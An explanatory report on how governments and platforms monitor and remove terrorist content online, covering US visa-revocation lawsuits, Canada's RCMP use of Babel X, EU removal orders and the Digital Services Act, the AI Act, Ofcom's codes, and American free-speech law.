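A broader definition of support for terrorism can multiply the number of people flagged even if the software makes no mistakes. Suppose that, among 100,000 students, 20 have praised a Hamas attack and 5,000 others have called for an arms embargo. A perfect tool looking for the first group finds 20 people. If officials decide that both kinds of statement are support for terrorism, it finds 5,020. An imperfect tool would appear to improve, because its precision (the share of flagged people who fit the definition) would rise when far more people fit it. Its accuracy figures would not show that nearly everyone it flagged had only called for an arms embargo.

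Officials later looked beyond support for terrorist groups. After an assassin killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the State Department revoked the visas of foreigners who had mocked or celebrated his death. Some had welcomed the killing in ugly terms, but none of the six examples the department published mentions support for a terrorist organisation. In October the department posted on X: "We heard Bluesky is a great place to research visa ..." Once an agency has staff and software for reading foreigners' posts, it can easily redirect them to a new subject.

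### Where the court cases stand

The first major ruling came in Massachusetts, in a case brought by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association. After a nine-day trial, Judge Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that the government was detaining and deporting people and revoking visas solely because of political speech, and that it intended to silence others. Armstrong had testified that the State Department had no policy of revoking visas over protected speech, and an ICE official had testified that the government did not target people solely for taking part in public protests. The judge agreed that no written policy existed but found that officials had followed an unwritten one.

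On 22 January 2026 the judge declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. He also gave the associations' members protection against retaliation. According to AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*, courts were to presume that any adverse change in a member's immigration status was retaliation for speech, unless the government proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. The appeals court has suspended that protection while it considers the matter.

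Outside groups want the appeals court to support a broad order against the policy. The ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v Rubio Amicus Brief* (2026) argues that any such order should also respect the associations' right to keep their membership private. Otherwise, noncitizens might have to identify themselves to the government to be protected from it. The appeal was still active on 29 October, the date of the *Government's Response and Reply* (2026).

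A second ruling, in California, dealt with the immigration law itself. One provision lets the Secretary of State make a foreigner deportable by personally determining that the person's presence or activities would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest. Another lets him revoke a visa at any time, at his discretion. On 28 August 2026 Judge Noël Wise ruled that using these powers against protected speech violates the First Amendment's protection of free expression and the Fifth Amendment's requirement that laws be clear enough to follow. She wrote that noncitizens were left to guess what American foreign policy was at any given moment, according to the Associated Press' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026).

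The two rulings are not fully independent, because both sides in California agreed to use the evidence and findings from Massachusetts. The second ruling also has limited practical effect. According to the Student Press Law Center's *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech* (2026), Wise declared the practice unconstitutional but did not order the government to stop, and the government can appeal.

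A third lawsuit concerns AI most directly. Three unions, representing car workers, communications workers and teachers, allege in EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) that the government uses automated tools and AI to monitor noncitizens' posts for views it dislikes. The U.S. government (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that immigration law bars the order the unions want and that they have not shown they are entitled to sue. EFF (2026), which represents the unions with two other organisations, reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the case proceed on 1 October 2026. He has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. If the unions obtain internal documents, the case may show which tools the government used.

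### Canada: what police bought with Babel X

The Canadian investigation examined how a police force, the RCMP, obtained its information. A member of parliament had complained in 2020 that the force might be using monitoring tools unlawfully and targeting protesters. The commissioner checked a sample of searches in one tool, Social Studio, and found no sign that officers had used it outside the force's mandate. The serious findings concerned Social Studio's successor, Babel X, made by the American company Babel Street.

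Babel X searches social media and translates search terms, but the RCMP's subscription also covered databases that other companies had compiled. These included material from the dark web and location data from mobile phones. One supplier estimated that 60% of its data came from sources that required an account or authentication. It warned in its licence agreement that results might include secret information that was illegal for the customer to possess. Another company's service focused on "infiltrating and maintaining access to closed sources". The RCMP nonetheless described everything available through Babel X as publicly available.

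The force had reviewed dozens of suppliers using a yes-or-no checklist about their privacy policies and recorded no risks for any of them. Some of those policies described only how the supplier handled its customers' data and did not cover the people whose posts it collected. When the commissioner's office asked Babel Street about its sources, the company declined to answer, citing trade secrets and confidentiality agreements.

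The RCMP argued that it collected nothing from Babel X, because officers who found a post there copied it from the original site, which they opened separately. The commissioner rejected this because the officers would not have known where to look without Babel X. The RCMP also said that it had no authority to investigate its supplier's contracts and could be sued if it tried. The commissioner had asked only for enough information to give reasonable assurance that the data were lawful, not for a formal investigation.

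The commissioner could not determine whether the collection was lawful, because the RCMP had not done the necessary checks. He did find that the force had broken transparency rules by failing to describe the collection properly to the public. He recommended that it stop using sources that require a login until it had reviewed each one. The RCMP refused and continued to use Babel X. The public got a detailed account of the problem, but the commissioner's main complaint remained unresolved.

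### The Netherlands: a coordinator that watched people

The Dutch dispute was about whether the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) had the power to monitor people at all. The NCTV analyses threats and coordinates the work of police, intelligence services and local councils. In 2021 the newspaper NRC reported that NCTV staff had for years followed individuals on social media, including activists and religious leaders, partly through accounts under false names. The NCTV had no legal power to investigate individuals, unlike the Dutch intelligence services, which can do so under a law that also provides for a specialist supervisor.

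The NCTV did have a practical reason to read the posts, since it has to warn councils about new extremist movements and needs to know what their leaders are saying. The law that followed gave it a legal basis for processing personal data when it analyses trends and threats, but left investigations of particular people to the police and intelligence services.

That boundary is sensible but hard to enforce. A report on a trend among online preachers may have to quote three of them by name, and an analyst who returns to the same three accounts every week is close to monitoring individuals. Under the Dutch law, people can at least ask whether the agency has crossed that boundary. In the American case, officials had broad legal powers, and the argument was about whether the Constitution allowed them to use those powers against speech.

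### Do people say less when they think officials are watching?

The best-known study of this question, by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects between January 2012 and August 2014. The subjects came from keywords the Department of Homeland Security used when monitoring social media. This period included June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents from the former contractor Edward Snowden that revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

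Penney used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and tests whether the level or direction changes afterwards. Views had been rising before June 2013, then fell abruptly and continued to decline. The fall was roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation. This suggests some people avoided lawful reading because they feared attention. An advantage of the method is that it measures what readers did instead of asking them.

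The fall in traffic to Wikipedia's terrorism articles could have other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had sent people to these articles, so some decline by the summer was likely anyway. Traffic counts from that period also left out Wikipedia's mobile site, so readers switching to phones would have appeared as a drop in traffic. Penney compared the results with less sensitive articles, which helps to rule out a general loss of traffic but not a fall in public interest in terrorism. The study is reasonable evidence of a chilling effect, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

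More recent American evidence is self-reported. According to EFF, union members who answered questions about the alleged surveillance programme most often said they had changed what they posted about the Trump administration. Many also said they had avoided rallies or being publicly identified with their union, and one had decided not to report a wage theft claim. The unions are using these answers in their lawsuit, and members who were afraid may have been more likely to respond.

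The evidence from Stanford University's student newspaper is stronger, because the government agreed to the facts. Noncitizen staff had quit, turned down assignments and asked editors to remove old articles. One decided not to publish an article about a vigil connected with Gaza. They feared the government's deportation and visa powers, so their behaviour shows the effect of arrests and official threats more than of monitoring alone. An anonymous student in the same case, who had a Canary Mission profile, gave up her main social media account and stopped attending protests. Her only remaining public gesture of support for Palestinians was wearing watermelon earrings, which she could easily take off.

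## What does the law require, and who checks the systems?

Stanford's student newspaper could sue American officials because those officials had used government power against foreign students. But when a platform deletes someone's post, the dispute is usually with a company, and the user's rights depend on the country. The EU lets authorities order removals and regulates how platforms treat users. Britain recommends particular detection tools and can require them in limited cases. The United States leaves most of these decisions to the companies.

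### The EU's one-hour removal orders

The EU's terrorist content regulation has applied since June 2022 to companies of any size that publish material their users upload and offer their services in the EU. A national authority that finds a terrorist post can send the company a removal order giving the post's web address and the reasons for the order. The company then has one hour to delete the post or block it throughout the EU. Except in an emergency, the authority must explain the procedure to a company at least 12 hours before sending that company its first order.

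A company can obey an order about a single post without AI, but it needs somebody on duty at night, which is much harder for a service with three employees than for Meta. If a technical failure makes removal impossible, or the order contains an obvious mistake, the company can tell the authority, and the one-hour deadline starts once the problem is resolved.

Suppose German police order a platform based in Dublin to remove the Meridian Brigade's winter appeal. They must send a copy of the order to the Irish authorities, who have 72 hours to review it if they choose. The company or the person who wrote the post also has 48 hours to demand a review. The post stays down during the review. If the Irish authorities find that the order seriously or manifestly breaches the regulation or fundamental rights, it loses its effect and the platform must restore the post. An order that is only doubtful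 remains in force.

The company and the user can also challenge the order in the German courts. The company must keep the removed material for six months so that it can be restored. The police can stop the company from telling the user about the removal for up to six weeks, and for another six if an investigation requires it, so some users will learn of an order long after the post has lost its news value.

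The European Commission's implementation report of February 2024 counted at least 349 orders from six countries by the end of 2023. Companies missed the one-hour deadline in ten cases, or about 3%. Germany's federal police alone issued 245 orders in 2025, about half as many as the year before. The Commission concluded that the regulation had helped to limit the spread of terrorist content. Its count measures how often companies complied, but not whether the authorities were right about the posts. The regulation also gave the Commission the much harder task of evaluating the effects on freedom of expression and the safeguards for users.

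### When a platform has to do more than obey orders

A national authority can decide that a company is "exposed to terrorist content", for example because it has received at least two final removal orders within a year. The company must then take "specific measures" to protect its service, and report on them within three months and every year afterwards. It can choose to hire moderators, make it easier for users to report posts or install detection software. If it uses software, it must provide safeguards against removing lawful material, in particular human oversight and verification.

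The authority can reject the company's measures as inadequate, but it cannot require automated tools or general monitoring of what users post. The Commission's original 2018 proposal would have let authorities impose automated detection. Many digital rights groups criticised that proposal, as did three UN special rapporteurs in a joint letter in December 2018, and the final text ruled out mandatory automated detection.

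This protection matters less to large platforms than to small ones. If a service receives a million posts a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, reading them all would take more than 1,000 full-time staff. A service of that size will use software whether or not the law requires it. A small forum can manage with user reports and a few moderators, and authorities cannot require it to buy a classifier.

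Many of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises their specific measures against terrorist content. In November 2024 it decided that TikTok, X and Meta's Instagram were exposed to such content. These decisions oblige the three companies to explain their methods to the regulator. They do not mean that the companies moderate worse than others, because a service with hundreds of millions of users will easily receive the two removal orders in a year that can lead to such a decision. A company that systematically or persistently fails to obey removal orders can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

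### What the Digital Services Act adds

The terrorist content regulation contains little about the far more common case in which a platform removes a post under its own rules, but the EU's Digital Services Act covers those decisions too. Under the Act, the platform must give the user a statement of reasons that names the rule or law, describes the facts and discloses whether software found the post or made the decision.

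All but the smallest platforms must also give users at least six months to appeal, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the appeals, and software may not decide them alone. Meta's software rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa Hospital video without human review, and Meta would breach this rule if it handled an EU user's appeal the same way. A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision does not bind the platform.

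Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties. They must assess how their services contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content, and how their moderation affects freedom of expression. An independent auditor checks them every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to offend it, but the auditor can examine internal records that outsiders never see. If the platform rejects one of the auditor's recommendations, it must explain why.

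Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from these platforms to study such risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the act, including by obstructing researchers' access to public data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

The act also bans general monitoring obligations. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), a legal critique of British plans, argues that Britain has diverged from the EU here because the preventive duties in its law point towards such monitoring.

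### How the AI Act treats moderation, policing and national security

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and its list of high-risk uses does not include content moderation. A platform's terrorism classifier therefore does not have to meet the Act's detailed rules on training data, record-keeping and accuracy, but it does have to meet the Digital Services Act's requirements on transparency and appeals.

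The law controls police tools more tightly. The AI Act bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Its high-risk list includes tools that help police assess a person's risk of offending, and tools that help immigration officials judge whether a traveller is a security risk. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. According to the act's preamble, software that financial intelligence units use to analyse reports from banks falls outside the high-risk category for police.

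The AI Act exempts systems used only for national security. The exemption depends on the purpose, so the Act could cover a social media monitoring product when a police force uses it to profile suspects but not when an intelligence service uses it. People scored by the intelligence service would have to rely on national law, such as the Dutch rules that give the intelligence services a specialist supervisor.

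### Britain: optional codes and compulsory notices

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, platforms must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering terrorist content, and quickly remove any they find. Ofcom explains that content is terrorist content if it amounts to a listed terrorism offence, and the list includes terrorist financing offences. An appeal for money for a banned group can therefore be terrorist content in Britain, as it can in the EU.

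A platform must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that the post amounts to an offence. Criminal courts require stronger proof, so a platform may have to remove a post even if a court would not convict its author.

Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend ways to meet these duties. A company that follows them counts as complying with the law. It can use other methods, but it must record them and explain how they meet its duties. The codes cannot recommend software that analyses private messages. The first codes, in force since March 2025, recommended hash matching only for child abuse images. For terrorism, they recommended removing accounts run by banned groups and having enough trained moderators to cope with a crisis.

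A Technology Notice, by contrast, is a binding order to use a particular tool. Ofcom (2026) describes the steps it must take before issuing one:

1. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, accredits the tool against the government's accuracy standards.
2. A skilled person reports on whether a notice is appropriate and what it might require.
3. Ofcom sends the company a warning notice and considers its response.
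4. Ofcom decides whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, taking into account how common the content is, what the company already does, and the risks to free expression and privacy.

A notice about terrorism content can only require a company to use an accredited tool on public content, whereas one about child abuse material can also cover private messages or require the company to try to develop a new tool. To decide what is public, Ofcom considers how many people in Britain can see the content, what restricts access and how easily users can forward it. A messaging channel that anyone can join would probably count as public, but a chat among six friends would not. The company may combine the tool with human moderators.

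Privacy campaigners have focused on this power. Of the more than 800 responses to Ofcom's consultation on Technology Notices, 782 came from an Open Rights Group campaign in support of end-to-end encryption. The restriction to public content addresses much of their concern when the power is used against terrorist content, but not when it is used against child abuse material.

Ofcom could not use the power until the accuracy standards took effect in September 2026. By mid-November it had not announced any accredited tool, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026).

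### The crisis protocol of June 2026

After an attack, footage and calls for revenge can spread faster than a platform's usual staff can review them. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), published on 9 June, recommends that companies prepare a plan for such events and follow it when one occurs. It also recommends that some of them set up a dedicated channel for police to contact them. Ofcom defines a crisis as an exceptional event that seriously endangers the British public and very probably results from a sharp rise in illegal or harmful content.

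Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, the measure applies to large services with at least a medium risk of one of the specified harms, which include terrorism, and to services of any size with a high risk.

The definition of a crisis might not cover a foreign attack. Footage of the Christchurch killings spread widely in Britain, but a company could reasonably doubt that it created a serious threat to public safety there. Companies are also tempted to remove more borderline posts during a crisis, as Meta did after October 2023, so a good plan would state when the company will return to its normal thresholds.

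### What the November 2026 codes recommend

On 16 November 2026 the government laid before Parliament amendments to four codes and a new code on proactive technology. The new code's title, as given on the culture department's page *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (DCMS, 2026), includes the words "unknown content", which might suggest that platforms will have to use classifiers to look for new terrorist propaganda.

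*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, a minister's statement to Parliament (Murray, 2026), presents the detection of previously unidentified material as a measure against child abuse images. For terrorism, the recommended technology is hash matching, which finds copies of known items. Martin reports that Ofcom had "a high degree of confidence" only in detection tools for child abuse images. Ofcom dropped a plan for automatic fraud detection and will consult in spring 2027 on extending proactive technology to more kinds of harm.

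DCMS's press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) used stronger language, announcing that hash matching "will also have to be used" against terrorist material on "all other platforms". Murray's statement the same day said "recommends", which fits the legal position better, because a company may choose another method if it can show that the method works. The scope may also be narrower than the press release implies. According to a note by Open Rights Group (2025), Ofcom's 2025 proposal covered large services with a medium or high risk, along with file-storage services.

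The table shows the position on terrorist content in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it asks of platforms | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First codes | Remove banned groups' accounts, act swiftly on illegal posts | Recommended | In force since March 2025 |
| Crisis protocol | Prepare a plan, and in some cases a police contact channel | Recommended | Takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the amended codes |
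| Hash matching | Find copies of known terrorist material | Recommended | Before Parliament, expected in February 2027 |
| Children's feeds | Keep out suspected terrorist content while the platform assesses it | Recommended | Before Parliament, expected in February 2027 |
| Classifiers for new terrorist content | Nothing yet | None | Consultation in spring 2027 |
| Technology Notice | Use an accredited tool on public posts | Binding | No accredited tool announced by mid-November |

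Parliament has 40 days to object to the November measures. If neither House objects, Ofcom may issue the codes, which come into force 21 days later.

In the Meridian Brigade case, a platform that followed the new recommendation would detect copies of the photograph it had already removed, but not Valley Winter Relief's picture of children in the snow, because no database contained it.

### What Ofcom can find out from X

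In May 2026 Ofcom's online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, said there was evidence that terrorist content and illegal hate speech were "persisting on some of the largest social media sites", according to The News' *X pledges crackdown on illegal content in UK*. X had just publicly promised to take an average of 24 hours to review terrorist and hate content that users report as illegal, and to review 85% of it within 48 hours, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). It also promised to block British users' access to reported accounts if it found they were run by or for banned groups. X will submit performance data every three months for a year (Ofcom, 2026).

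These targets leave room for long delays. X could review 85% of reports in an average of ten hours, take more than four days on average to review the remaining 15%, and still meet both targets. The targets also measure only how fast X reviews a post, so a quick but wrong decision still counts towards meeting them.

X met the targets in its first report, which Ofcom discussed in October. Even so, the regulator remained concerned about how effectively X removes illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, an Italian report, says that the same material seems to reappear after X removes it, which is the problem hash matching is meant to solve. Ofcom plans to check X's figures with its own tests, which matters because X otherwise supplies all the evidence about its own performance.

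Ofcom can also demand data that companies would rather keep private. In February 2026 it asked Meta, TikTok and X how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. Audience figures are useful because a removal total does not show whether anyone saw the posts first. The companies argued in court that the demands were disproportionate, and X expected to spend millions of pounds answering them. *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the High Court dismissed their challenge on 30 October. Companies can be fined up to 10% of global turnover for the most serious breaches of the Online Safety Act.

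### Why American law is different

The First Amendment protects much speech that EU law would class as terrorist content. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, the government may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. A post praising a past attack would rarely meet that test, so Congress could not order platforms to remove everything the EU's definition covers.

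Federal law, however, makes it a crime to knowingly give a listed group money, services or other material support. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld this ban even for people who wanted to train listed groups in peaceful methods, but it distinguished such coordinated help from independent advocacy. It would normally be legal for an American to write in praise of the Brigade but illegal to send it $20.

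Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and over good-faith decisions to remove posts. It does not protect them from federal criminal prosecution, so a company that knowingly provided services to a listed group could still face charges.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack in which an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, arguing that they had aided the attack by letting the group use their services and by recommending its content. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim without relying on Section 230. It reasoned that the companies had treated Islamic State much like any other user, that their algorithms matched all kinds of content with people likely to view it, and that the family had not connected the services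 closely enough to the attack. Under American civil law, failing to remove terrorist content is therefore not, by itself, aiding terrorism. The court left open whether a platform could be liable if it deliberately gave a group special help.

Later rulings have concerned recommendations, where the law is less settled. In 2024 a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over a dangerous challenge it had recommended to her daughter, who died attempting it. The judges reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and so outside Section 230. In February 2025, however, another appeals court held in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 barred a claim by the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. She had argued that Facebook's algorithm helped to radicalise the gunman. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

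American courts can block even transparency rules. California passed a law requiring large platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. X sued, and in September 2024 an appeals court found that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment. California later agreed not to enforce them. In London, X lost its argument against giving Ofcom more detailed information.

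American officials may ask a platform to remove a post, much as European police do with referrals, but they may not use threats to force its removal. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court rejected a case about federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the removals at issue. A user who suspects that the government caused a removal therefore needs evidence that usually only the platform and the government have.

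### What each overseer can see and change

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Internal figures and documents it demands from companies | Can order improvements and impose fines, but rarely settles one user's complaint |
| Court | Evidence about a particular dispute | Can cancel an order or strike down a law, often after months or years |
| Auditor under the Digital Services Act | A very large platform's internal records and systems | Can make recommendations, which the platform must follow or explain |
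| Meta's Oversight Board | The post, the user's statement and Meta's answers | Can restore the post, but only recommend new rules |
| GIFCT's board | How the hash-sharing database operates | Can change the rules for members, but not their removal decisions |
| UN special rapporteur | Laws, public evidence and what governments and victims disclose | Can criticise and propose, with no power to compel anyone |
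| Researcher | Public posts, and internal data if a platform provides them | Can publish findings that others may act on |

All of these checks could miss the error in the earlier example, in which a party rally photograph was wrongly hashed as Brigade propaganda. A user might win an appeal on one platform while the hash stayed in the shared database. A regulator would see a slight rise in successful appeals, and an auditor would find the mistake only by happening to examine that post. A court could investigate properly, but few people would pay for a lawsuit over one picture. A researcher could not identify the error from a hash.

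Outsiders can find terrorist posts that stay online more easily than posts that were wrongly removed. Ofcom can run test searches on X, and Tech Against Terrorism found 10,000 links in a month without special access. Regulators therefore tend to have better evidence of what platforms miss than of what they wrongly remove, which may influence what regulators demand.

Intelligence agencies are even harder to oversee. Platform regulators have no authority over them, and courts usually can't act unless someone who knows about the surveillance brings a claim. A UN rapporteur can raise the subject publicly without a claimant, but governments can ignore the criticism.

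### Do deadlines and penalties cause over-removal?

Critics of these laws argue that a company facing a fine will delete any doubtful post, because leaving the post up creates a legal risk and removing it creates almost none. A short deadline makes this worse by leaving no time for legal advice.

France's Constitutional Council accepted this argument in June 2020. It struck down a law that gave platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official request and 24 hours to remove clearly illegal hate speech that users reported. It objected that, under the one-hour rule, officials alone decided what was illegal and companies had no time to get a judge's ruling before complying. Yet in August 2022 the Council approved a French law applying the EU regulation, which has the same one-hour deadline. That law let users and companies get a court decision within 72 hours of applying, and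 let an independent official challenge orders. The Council evidently considered these safeguards more important than the length of the deadline.

Defenders of the EU system can point out that an authority has already identified and assessed each post, so the company does not have to guess. The 4% fine applies to systematic or persistent failure, not to one late removal. Authorities had also sent only 349 orders by the end of 2023. Even if all of them had been wrong, they would explain very little of the wrongful removal that users complain about.

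Authorities send far more referrals than orders, so the small number of orders does not settle the matter. A referral carries no one-hour deadline or fine, but also no right to cross-border review. The company decides under its own rules, which may prohibit more than the law does, and it may comply partly because it knows an order could follow. The fall in German orders in 2025 is equally consistent with companies cooperating more readily on genuine terrorist content and with their checking referrals less carefully.

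The Digital Services Act gives companies some reason to avoid mistakes, since they can also be fined for ignoring appeals. But a platform normally faces no fine for a single wrongful removal if it handles the appeal correctly.

Ofcom's dealings with X mostly push the company to remove more posts. X has published targets for how quickly it reviews reports, and Ofcom wants it to remove illegal posts more effectively. X could satisfy both demands by deleting more of what users report, including lawful posts. To check for this, Ofcom could have reviewers examine a random sample of the removals covered by each quarterly report and publish the share of removed posts that were lawful.
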